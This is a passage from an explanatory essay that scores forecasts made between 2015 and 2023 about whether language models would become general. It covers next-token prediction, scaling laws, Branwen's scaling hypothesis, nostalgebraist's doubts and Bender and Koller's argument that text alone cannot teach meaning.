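# How forecasts about the generality of language models fared, 2015 to 2023

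## What was being forecast and how it can be scored

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. In 2015 engineers mostly used these models as parts of other systems, such as speech recognisers and translators. By the end of 2023, models first trained on the same prediction task were writing working code, answering exam questions and holding long conversations.

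Several people made predictions in advance about how general language models could become. Some machine learning researchers expected scale to bring general ability, some linguists and cognitive scientists held that text alone cannot teach meaning, and Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report that advanced AI would arrive as many bounded services. These claims are not easy to compare with events, because "general" meant several different things and many of the claims had no date.

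### Predicting the next word

*Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), works through a small example. A model receives the words "So long and thanks for" and returns a probability for every word that might come next. The textbook cuts the vocabulary to four words, and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next. If that word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The loss is zero when the model puts all the probability on the right word, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

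Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network that determine its output, also called weights) to lower the average of this loss over long stretches of text. Nobody has to mark the right answers, because the text already contains them.

To generate text, the software draws a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats. Other tasks can also be turned into prediction. To classify sentiment, Jurafsky and Martin give the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probability of "positive" with that of "negative". The basic idea dates back at least to 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon submitted *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, which estimated the redundancy of English from experiments in predicting the next letter from the text before it.

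### What language models were for in 2015

*Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) lists speech recognition, machine translation and summarisation as the tasks in which language models had played a key role. In a speech recogniser, for instance, one part of the system proposes several transcriptions that fit the sound, and the language model helps to pick the one most probable as a sentence. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) likewise argues for larger training sets with speech recognition and translation as the intended uses.

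These researchers measured progress by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 30 means that the model did as well as if every word had been one of 30 equally likely options. Jozefowicz and colleagues, at Google, lowered the best perplexity for a single model on the billion-word benchmark from 51.3 to 30.0, equivalent to a fall in average loss from 3.94 to 3.40. They called language modelling crucial for language understanding, but their practical argument was that a better language model often, "although not always", improves the system that uses it.

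In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) trained a network to predict the next word, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for training on a labelled task. When the task was sorting newsgroup emails by topic, this cut the error rate from 18.0% to 15.3%. On long film reviews, though, next-word prediction did less well than first training the network to read a text and reproduce it. Dai and Le suggested that next-word prediction might be a short-term objective that leads the network to retain only what it needs for the next few words. They offered this as a guess about one result, so it does not count as a failed forecast about language models, though it could easily be presented as one.

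### How the training changed

Dai and Le's procedure has two stages, now called pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, trains a model to predict the next token in a broad body of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task or style. In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used this procedure in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained OpenAI's GPT model on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for a range of language tasks.

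The next step was to leave out the second stage. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, pretrained GPT-2 on about 8 million web documents and then tested it on tasks such as translation and question answering without changing its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, did the same with the much larger GPT-3 and set out the vocabulary that later writers adopted. In zero-shot use, the model gets only a description of the task. In one-shot use, the prompt (the text a user gives the model) also contains one worked example, and in few-shot use it contains more, typically 10 to 100 in their tests. Fine-tuning changes the weights and usually takes thousands of labelled examples or more. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model in few-shot use learns a new task on the spot or recognises a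 pattern from pretraining, so few-shot success is stronger evidence of what a model can do than of how it does it.

Post-training is all the training a model gets after pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin describe its two usual parts, which are training on instructions paired with good responses and then training on pairs of answers where people have marked one as better. ChatGPT is a poor test of any claim about text prediction alone because it went through post-training, unlike the GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues tested.

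| Date | Model | Parameters | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Dai and Le's network | not stated | next-word prediction as a first stage before a labelled task |
| February 2016 | Jozefowicz and colleagues' best single model | 1.04 billion | a large recurrent network that did without the older word-count models |
| 2018 | GPT | 117 million | the Transformer, a newer network design, pretrained once and fine-tuned for many tasks |
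| 2018 | BERT | about 300 million | prediction of hidden words from the text on both sides |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | many tasks from the prompt alone |
| 2019 to 2020 | Megatron-LM, T5, Turing-NLG | 8, 11 and 17 billion | mainly size |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | strong few-shot use |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | unpublished | post-training for conversation, open to the public |
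| March 2023 | GPT-4 | unpublished | images as well as text in the input |

The 2016 model looks nearly as big as GPT-2 in the table, but 820 million of its parameters were in the final layer, which held a separate set of numbers for each of almost 800,000 words. It was also trained on shuffled sentences, so its training data contained no longer passages. A forecast that ties an ability to a parameter count is therefore hard to apply to the earliest models in the table, and outsiders cannot check it at all for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

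### Four senses of generality

A forecast about whether language models would become general could concern the range of tasks a system handles, its performance on tasks it wasn't trained for, its grasp of meaning, or whether one system does the work of many. In practice, a system can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others.

GPT illustrates breadth on its own. It beat the previous best results on 9 of the 12 tasks in its paper, but it was fine-tuned separately for each one. By 2018, the forecast that one pretraining run would serve many language tasks had come true, but the forecast that fine-tuning would become unnecessary had not yet done so.

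The GPT-2 paper examined how well a language model performs tasks it was not specifically trained for. Radford and colleagues criticised existing systems as "narrow experts" rather than "competent generalists". In their formulation, a system for one task estimates p(output | input), while a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same English paragraph calls for different outputs in translation and summarisation. A language model can take a description of the task as part of its input text, so it needs no separate mechanism for this. GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, without using any of the more than 127,000 training examples, matching or beating three of four baseline systems. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, it scored only 4%.

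A claim that a model performed a task without being trained for it is a claim about the training data as well as the method, because text gathered from the web may contain the test. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for overlap with the test sets and found that it had little effect on most datasets, but they withheld or flagged the results for a few.

A grasp of meaning is harder to assess, because people disagree about what would show it. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (OpenAI, 2017) reported that a model trained only to predict the text of Amazon product reviews had come to represent whether a review was favourable, precisely enough for researchers to read off and manipulate that representation. This could be called the beginning of understanding or, with some support from the paper's own explanation, the learning of a regularity that helps predict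 the words of a review. Since the result fits both descriptions, a verdict on meaning depends on what the forecaster had agreed to count as meaning before the result came in.

The last sense, one system doing the work of many, is partly about organisations. A single model might be able to translate, write code and tutor students while companies still prefer to build a separate product for each. In a middle case, a developer pretrains one model and then fine-tunes a different copy for each job. That is one system if we count pretraining runs, but several if we count the sets of weights in use. Drexler's forecast is mostly about this last sense, and it can look right or wrong depending on the count, so a scorer has to choose the count before looking at the evidence.

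### Scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast starts with recording who made it, when, in what words, and what would have counted against it at the time. The last of these tends to matter most to the verdict. A forecast is borne out if events clearly went with it and refuted if they clearly went against it. It is partly borne out if it held in one sense of generality, or in one part of its wording, and failed in another. It is not testable as stated if no realistic observation could have settled it. Verdicts hold as of the end of 2023, and later evidence is noted separately where it would change one.

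In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his 2020 essay on GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen judged by eye from the published graphs that benchmarks such as WinoGrande, which tests commonsense reasoning about what a pronoun refers to, "would fall by 10t parameters", meaning 10 trillion. The author and rough date are clear, and the prediction is close to being a good forecast. However, it is tied to a model size instead of a year, and it is not testable as worded because "fall" has no threshold. If the threshold had been human-level accuracy, a model of that size that fell short would have counted against the prediction.

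The evidence that counts against a claim also depends on the type of claim. A dated numerical forecast is the easiest to score, though rarely on its own. If someone gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, that does not refute the forecast, since such events should happen one time in five. Forecasts are therefore usually scored by averaging over many of them with a measure such as the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 20% forecast scores 0.64 and an 80% forecast scores 0.04. A forecast can also be accurate about a quantity that matters less than it seems to. Branwen noted that GPT-3's raw scores on several standard benchmarks would not have led anyone to expect its range of creative output. A researcher who had extrapolated perplexity correctly would still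 not have known which abilities were coming.

One clear counterexample refutes a claim that a kind of system can never do something, but no number of years without one proves it. When a possible counterexample appears, people tend to dispute whether it is the right kind of system and whether its performance is really what the claim ruled out. For example, GPT-4 is a doubtful counterexample to claims about learning from text alone, because it takes images and has been through post-training. The fairest approach seems to be to judge such claims by tests that the people making them proposed before the models existed.

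Arguments about what is possible in principle make no prediction about any year. The GPT-2 paper contains such an argument. Suppose that some documents consist of an instruction to translate, an English text and its French version. A model that predicted every token as well as possible would also be the best possible translator of these examples, because the French version is part of the text it predicts. This reasoning about an idealised case looks sound to me, but no event could confirm it, and Radford and colleagues immediately say that the real problem is whether anyone can train a model close enough to that ideal. Readers can check the steps of such an argument and score any practical forecast its author drew from it, but they shouldn't count the argument itself as a correct forecast when a later model translates well.

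### Two traps

People can easily be credited with forecasts they made only after the event. Branwen advocated scaling before most people had heard of it, but he wrote that GPT-3 surprised him. He had expected a model closer to 100 billion parameters, and he had thought the results of other large models suggested that the gains from scale were starting to tail off. He credits OpenAI with the forecast. The date of his essay can also mislead, because he has edited it since GPT-3 appeared. The online version cites a 2021 paper in its main argument and links to *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025. A forecast in a text like that counts from the earliest dated copy that contains it.

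Vague forecasts are easy to read generously. Branwen cites the roboticist Hans Moravec as having estimated, decades earlier, that computing power would make the first "sub-human" systems feasible in the 2020s, and he judges that this forecast was holding up. He may be right, but "sub-human" covers everything from a program slightly better than an insect to one slightly worse than a person, and it is hard to think of a state of AI in the 2020s that would have contradicted the forecast. Only Moravec's estimate of the price of computation can be scored.

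Readers can also score a text too generously by remembering its successful forecasts and forgetting the others. Branwen expected scaling to continue after GPT-3, which it did. In the same essay he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research approach in response, much less start an "arms race". By the end of 2023 Google, Meta and Anthropic had each released large language models of their own, so the second forecast failed and should be counted along with the first.

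## The case that predicting text would lead to general ability

Optimists argued that a model with a low enough training loss must have captured whatever led people to write the words they did, including grammar, facts, arithmetic and the intentions of other people. The idea is older than GPT-3, but the researchers who came close to it before 2020 hedged it heavily and mostly made smaller claims.

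### From prediction to ability

Let p be the probability with which each token really follows the tokens before it, across some body of human writing, and let q be the probability that a model gives it. The average loss then has two parts:

average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text. It is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows p exactly, since a writer could often have chosen another word. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the real ones. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when q equals p. The argument runs from there:

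1. Training cannot change the entropy of the text, so it can lower the loss only by bringing q closer to p.
2. Human writing contains sums, translations, quarrels and proofs. Where writers usually get these right, a model can match p only by giving a high probability to the right continuation.
3. A model cannot do this by storing every answer. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers to add, for instance, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters for everything.
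4. A model with a low enough loss must therefore contain something that does the work of addition, of grammar and so on.

Suppose a detective novel ends with the words "The murderer was", and four suspects remain. A model that only recognises the four as characters gives each a probability of 0.25, so its loss on the name is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. A model that has kept track of the alibis and who had the key might give the right name a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. A model trained only to predict text can therefore lower its loss by learning to deduce.

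A model could also do fairly well without understanding the clues. Crime writers seldom make the most obvious suspect the culprit, and learning that habit alone might raise the probability of the right name to 0.4, a loss of 0.92. A moderate improvement may therefore come from a shortcut, and the argument is only secure for a loss close to the minimum. The argument is also about predicting what writers write, whether or not it is correct. If novelists tend to leave a certain kind of hole in their plots, the best predictor reproduces the hole.

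### What researchers claimed beforehand

The same argument can be made in terms of compression. A program can use a model's probabilities to store each token in about −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the model gave that token, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. Marcus Hutter's human knowledge compression contest of 2006 rests on this idea. In 2011 Ronan Collobert and colleagues compared Shannon's estimate for English, 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, with the 1.46 that a simple statistical model had reached. Branwen quotes the passage in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Shannon's estimate came from human subjects, who could draw on all their knowledge of the language and the world. Collobert and colleagues asked whether a machine could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" by closing the remaining gap of about 0.2 bits, but they left the question open.

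The claims of 2015 were narrower. Dai and Le reported that language models "can be used as a pretraining method" for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, which reads text piece by piece and carries a running set of numbers forward. They hoped that large amounts of unlabelled text would bring further improvement, but they said this about their other method, which trained a network to reproduce its input text. In the same year, Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Li Fei-Fei found that learning to predict text had led recurrent networks to develop single units that tracked fairly mechanical things, such as the position within a line or whether the text was inside a quotation.

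In 2017, three OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the text of product reviews and found that one of its units tracked sentiment, meaning whether a review was positive or negative. At the outset, according to *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, it was "not immediately clear" that a task as low-level as predicting the next byte (roughly, the next character) would lead a network to represent anything high-level. The researchers trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, 38 billion bytes in all. One pass through the data took about a month on four graphics processors.

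They then froze the network, ran labelled reviews through it and fitted a simple linear classifier to the final values of its 4,096 units. On sentences from film reviews, the classifier was right 91.8% of the time, against 90.2% for the previous best system, which combined 30 models. A few hundred labelled sentences were enough to beat every earlier result. One unit held most of the useful information. On longer film reviews from the IMDB website, a threshold on that unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, and all 4,096 units together gave 92.88%. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text, the reviews were mostly favourable or unfavourable accordingly.

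The researchers trained the network without sentiment labels, although they needed labels to find the unit and set the threshold. The gains also shrank on text less like product reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew 10,000-fold. It reached 95.22%, compared with 95.64% for a linear classifier that used only short word sequences. The network did worse than older methods on a test of how closely two sentences match in meaning, which used descriptions of images and videos.

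The researchers called it "an open question" why the network had isolated sentiment so cleanly, though they suspected that representing sentiment helps with prediction. They claimed that the ordinary language-modelling objective "is sufficient to learn high-quality representations", but thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to capture the exact sentiment of a review. These remarks fit the argument from prediction, because training leads a network to represent only what helps it predict its training text. The researchers proposed training on a wider mix of text, which OpenAI did with GPT-2.

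The GPT paper, like Dai and Le's, claimed only that pretraining gives a better starting point for fine-tuning. The GPT-2 paper came closest to the full argument with its idealised translator, but Radford and colleagues immediately hedged it.

These forecasts made modest claims, which came true. Pretraining on plain text became the usual first stage of training, and broader text brought broader ability. GPT-3's success is evidence for the researchers' reasoning, but none of them named a model size, a date or a list of abilities, so they did not forecast GPT-3 itself.

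### How fast the loss falls

The argument so far contains no rate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied one. They trained Transformers, the network design behind GPT, in sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, then measured the loss on text they had held back. For a model with plenty of data that trains until it stops improving, the results fit a simple formula:

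L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, and increasing N 100-fold multiplies it by 100^−0.076, or 0.70. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for 1.5 billion parameters and 1.62 for 150 billion, which means perplexity falls from about 10 to about 5.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted formulas of the same shape to the amount of data and to computation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the exponents in these formulas.

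| What grows | Exponent | Loss after a hundredfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.70 times as large | about 9,000-fold |
| Training data | 0.095 | 0.65 times as large | about 1,500-fold |
| Computation, spent in the best proportions | 0.050 | 0.79 times as large | about a million-fold |

Each formula holds only while the other two quantities are not in short supply. For example, a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to keep a data shortage from hurting its performance. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra computation should go into larger models ("Big models may be more important than big data"), advice that later work revised. They also tested the models on Wikipedia, books and other text outside the training set. The loss there fell in parallel with the loss on the training distribution, so the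 improvement was not confined to one kind of web page.

These results made the optimists' case much stronger, because anyone planning a larger model could now estimate its loss before paying for it. But the results did not connect loss to abilities, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to investigate whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful language tasks. They thought it might, and that abilities could improve suddenly even while the loss fell smoothly, just as an economy's steady growth does not show which technologies are behind it. They had no theory to explain their formulas, and wrote that this made it hard to know when to trust them.

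*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* also stated that its trends must eventually end. Its formula for parameters predicts a loss that falls towards zero as the number of parameters grows, but real text has an entropy above zero. Two of the paper's fits contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations) and a trillion parameters, with a loss near 1.7. The paper predicted that the formulas would fail at or before that point, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. It also conjectured that the point might mark the best performance Transformer language models can reach. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months later, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of that amount.

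### The scaling hypothesis

Branwen combined the argument from prediction with these curves. He argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that once researchers have a network design that scales, they need only train larger versions and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally", because such behavior is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He contrasts this strong form of the hypothesis with a weak form, which he ascribes to the AI company DeepMind. In the weak form, general intelligence requires several algorithms that researchers have to find one at a time, even if each improves with scale.

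Branwen describes how prediction turns into ability in stages, with rough figures from his experience of small networks that predict characters. Guessing at random among all possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies lowers the loss to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. Associations between words ("Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely) take it below 3, and at about 2 the sentences begin to make sense. Later gains are tiny. A model that always picks the right pronoun for a character called Janelle beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence. Keeping track of who is alive, or of whether ice cream in a freezer melts, lowers the average loss by far less again. Branwen puts human performance near 0.7 bits and thinks most of what people call intelligence is learned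 in the last few tenths of a bit before a model reaches that level.

He then asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicted as well as a person "for every string". That is a much stronger condition than predicting as well on average. He estimates GPT-3's loss at 1.73 nats per token. At 4.3 characters per token, which Kaplan and colleagues report for their own web text, this is about 0.58 bits per character, already below his figure for humans. The comparison is loose because the texts differ and the human estimates are rough. But a model can clearly do well on average by remembering names, dates and stock phrases while predicting worse than people wherever the next word depends on reasoning.

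Branwen acknowledges that most of this is explanation after the event. Before GPT-3, he writes, the argument "never struck me as convincing" because it felt like a magic trick. He lists several ways it could have failed. Training might have needed more text than exists, or models a hundred orders of magnitude larger. Abstraction might have required a completely different design, or the models might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that none of these had happened. He knows of no one who had predicted, in numbers, that the approach would work at the size it did.

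His explanation of GPT-3's new abilities has the same weakness. He proposes that a large network holds many candidate solutions at once. Those that memorise dominate early, but they become too bulky as the data grows, and at some point a solution that does arithmetic takes over. This may well be right, but it would have fitted equally well if the new abilities had appeared at ten times GPT-3's size, so GPT-3 does little to confirm it.

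In the essay, Branwen expected developers to go 100 to 1,000 times beyond GPT-3 and thought that models with trillions of parameters would be useful. He calculated that if the curve held for 1,000 times more computation, the loss would fall from 1.73 to about 1.24, but he said he did not know which abilities would come with it. In a footnote he extrapolated, "irresponsibly" by his own description, to the point where a model would predict text as well as a person. He estimated that this would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation, which the largest training runs would reach in 2027 if their computation kept doubling every 3.4 months. He thought the absurdity of such figures was a good reason to expect the doubling to stop.

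Branwen appears to have mixed units when he wrote that GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. The 3.3 is in bits (log₂ of a perplexity of 10), but the 1.73 appears to be in nats (natural-logarithm units), since the computation formula of Kaplan and colleagues, which uses nats, gives about 1.76 for GPT-3. GPT-2's loss was 2.30 nats, so the fall was about 25%. Branwen had asked what another 30% drop might bring, given how much a 50% drop had brought. After the correction, the drop he projected is slightly larger than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which makes his question more pressing.

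Two years later Branwen (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, held to his position, writing that "the curves have not bent". He predicted that over the next two years ordinary models would stop gaining parameters and video generation would be the next field where scaling would succeed. He also expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later marked this forecast as his most important mistake, citing ChatGPT. He also made a point that helps his critics, that a model memorises an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning, because facts lower the loss constantly and reasoning does so only occasionally.

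### Perfect predictors and affordable ones

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist based an objection on much the same observation. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021) agrees with the optimists that the loss will keep falling with more data and computation, that it could fall all the way to the entropy of text, and that a model that got there would have a large share of all human abilities. But nost disputes that the models become more capable fast enough to matter. The scaling laws are highly relevant if the next real gain takes ten times more computation, but if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times more, nobody could ever build a perfect predictor, even though it would be general. The most valuable abilities might depend on a final reduction in loss too small to distinguish from noise.

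Correctly predicting the culprit in a detective novel barely lowers a model's average loss. If the model gives the culprit's name a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.25, its loss on that token falls by 1.28. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the reduction is about 0.000013. Kaplan and colleagues found that two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can differ in loss by about 0.02, some 1,500 times as much. Their models also read at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so they could not use a clue from an early chapter to name the culprit at the end. But the skills that solve the mystery, such as remembering who knows what, also help predict many other sentences in the novel and in other texts. These skills therefore affect the loss more than the culprit's name alone suggests, though the formulas can't be used to calculate how much more.

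In 2021, the case for fast enough progress rested on GPT-3 being clearly more capable than GPT-2, and nost thought the evidence for that was poor. A language model learns to guess how a text continues, which can include guessing the mistakes its writer would make, so a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the ability. A better answer from a larger model does not prove that it has more of the ability either, because larger models are also better at working out which task a prompt is meant to set. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, although BERT-Large generally had more examples to learn from. nost wanted researchers to train models of different sizes directly on the ability in question and then compare them.

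nost's own forecast was that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language work that one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3, and they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. That last part is nearly impossible to score, because nost had read tens of thousands of samples and seen small models both succeed and fail at almost everything. On that standard an occasional success by GPT-2 shows that a later ability was there all along. nost published the draft in November 2021, four months after writing it, with a note withdrawing full support for some of its claims. Another note reported early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which two tasks improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. The draft had argued that abilities almost never arrive that way.

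The best reply was a comment on the post by janus, another pseudonymous writer. Many tasks need a long chain of correct steps, so a small gain in accuracy at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the task. If a task takes 100 tokens and any serious mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. At 99% per token it succeeds more than one time in three, and at 99.9% about nine times in ten. A gradual fall in loss could therefore take a model from almost always failing a task to usually succeeding within a modest range of scale, as Kaplan and colleagues had suspected. janus had seen something like this in experiments where larger models solved mathematics problems in several steps.

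nost had not considered this and took it seriously, but pointed out that writing ordinary prose is also a long chain of steps, and its quality improves smoothly with scale. The calculation produces a jump only if scaling happens to carry the success rate per step through the narrow range between roughly 90% and 99.9%. For any given task, nobody could say in advance whether it would.

janus expected general ability to come from a language model inside a larger system that could filter and correct its output, and saw the model as the starting point for such a system. nost agreed that a text generator works better with a separate critic, having noticed the same division in their own thinking, but doubted that a Transformer trained to predict text would develop such a critic internally. nost thought prediction alone would produce better and better imitations of reasoning for a long time before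 it had to produce real reasoning.

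## The case that text alone cannot teach meaning

nost and janus disagreed about how much training a model needs before prediction turns into reasoning, but neither disputed that text contains most of what a model has to learn. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, did dispute it. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, argued that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning", whatever its design and however much it reads. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They wrote with BERT and GPT-2 in mind, at a time when researchers and journalists often described such models as understanding language.

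### Form, intent and meaning

Form, for Bender and Koller, is anything one can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, which might be to inform someone, to ask for something or just to be sociable. Intents concern things outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" has a window in mind, though the thing can also be abstract, like a bank account, or imaginary. Meaning is the relation between expressions and intents:

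M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i.

Listeners work out a speaker's intent by starting from what linguists call conventional or standing meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same wherever anyone uses it. They combine this with knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to infer from the name that the photographer wants the pose with one hand inside the coat. Bender and Koller hold that standing meanings also connect to something outside language, because it must be possible to check them against some model of the world.

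With these definitions in place, the argument is short:

1. Meaning relates expressions to things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn how two sets of things correspond by studying only one of them.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning.

By "language model" they mean a system trained only to predict strings.

The argument resembles the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room of 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle assumed that the answers were as good as a native speaker's but denied that anyone in the room understood them. Bender and Koller claim instead that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", so their case is partly a claim about behaviour.

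### The octopus and the Java programs

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and he eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. He has never seen the islands, so he could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

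One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. He manages small talk, because those messages mainly have to be friendly and coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O has seen B respond to similar-looking messages about mangoes and nails, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because she assumes the reply comes from a person who means something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller say that O fails here, because a useful answer requires him to connect the words to real bears and sticks and to reason about them.

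The catapult scene usefully shows that a fluent reply is weak evidence of understanding, because the reader may be supplying the meaning. The bear scene is weaker. Sahlgren and Carlsson objected in *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) that it confuses two handicaps, since O knows only text and has also never come across the subject. A person who knew nothing about fighting bears would hardly do better. In a February 2021 preprint, they imagined O connected to a transatlantic internet cable for some 20 years and asked whether a sensible answer about bears and sticks would still be so unlikely. They agreed that even this octopus would not recognise a bear if it met one.

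The second thought experiment removes the problem of expertise. The meaning of a computer program is easy to state, since it is the function from the program's inputs to its outputs. Bender and Koller imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing website GitHub, with no compiler, compiled code, or sample inputs or outputs. The model must then give the result of running a program. They call the test ridiculous and unfair, and say this is the point, because the training data lack the information the test requires. In a parallel case, a model gets English text and photographs with nothing connecting the two, then must say how many of the dogs in a picture are jumping.

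Another argument comes from how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. The deciding factor seems to be joint attention, where child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. This is good evidence about children, but a language model is a very different learner. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, cites an estimate that an average American child has heard 10 to 50 million words by the age of five, whereas GPT-3's training text was 300 billion tokens. A child's failure to learn from a modest amount of speech is weak evidence about what a machine can learn from thousands of times as much language.

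### Can one side of a relation reveal the other?

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can learn a correspondence from one side of it. That claim is not true in general. Statisticians often infer hidden things from observations alone. A hidden Markov model, for instance, assumes that an unseen state lies behind each observation, and fitting the model can sometimes recover those states, though not their names.

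Julian Michael applied this to O in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). Suppose O has worked out, from messages alone, where every colour word lies on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. He doesn't know what any of these words refers to. He then comes ashore and asks A to show him something light, something dark, and so on for the six words at the ends of the scales. He can now point to something lavender, although nobody has shown him that colour. Michael says O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". In the conference's online discussion, Bender accepted that a "toe hold" outside language, combined with the structure in text, could in principle take a learner a long way.

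Bender and Koller are still right about O before he surfaces. But if a few demonstrations are enough to complete his knowledge, then he could have learned most of what he needed to understand meaning from text, and "cannot learn meaning" misleadingly describes what he lacks.

The Java example has a different weakness, which Bender and Koller acknowledge. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which check whether a function returns the right output for a given input. They accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but say that its developers would first have to give it the ability to identify and interpret them, which they count as "partial grounding". Michael replied that developers don't need to build in this ability. A typical unit test has the form assertEquals(f(x), y), so a model that has read as far as the comma has to predict y, and the reliable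 way to do that is to work out f(x). Other code also contains clues to its meaning. For example, programmers nearly always look up items in a list by numbers that fall within its length, which constrains the result of the arithmetic before the lookup.

If unit tests count as more than form, then "form alone" is much narrower than "text alone". Ordinary web text is full of worked sums, questions with answers, and translations next to their originals, and Radford and colleagues had pointed out English–French pairs in GPT-2's training text. The Java argument is sound for a collection of code with no examples of what the code does, but nobody proposed to train a model on that. However, no amount of text contains the objects that words like "coconut" refer to.

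Bender and Koller count some data as more than form, including photographs paired with text, dialogues marked for whether the speaker got the point across, and reading tests that come with answers. They say a system could conceivably learn meaning from such data to the extent that the data represent the speaker's intent. Post-training on human ratings looks similar to the marked dialogues, so their argument arguably doesn't cover ChatGPT and GPT-4.

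Bender and Koller add that more text would not help O, the octopus in their thought experiment, because people constantly form new intents and O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Optimists agree that no model can store every answer, but conclude that a good predictor must contain something that works answers out. Bender and Koller's argument also needs the premise that O cannot generalise correctly without meaning, which is the point in dispute.

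### Thesis, predictions and advice

*Climbing towards NLU* makes three kinds of claim, and its readers have often treated a success or failure of one as settling the others.

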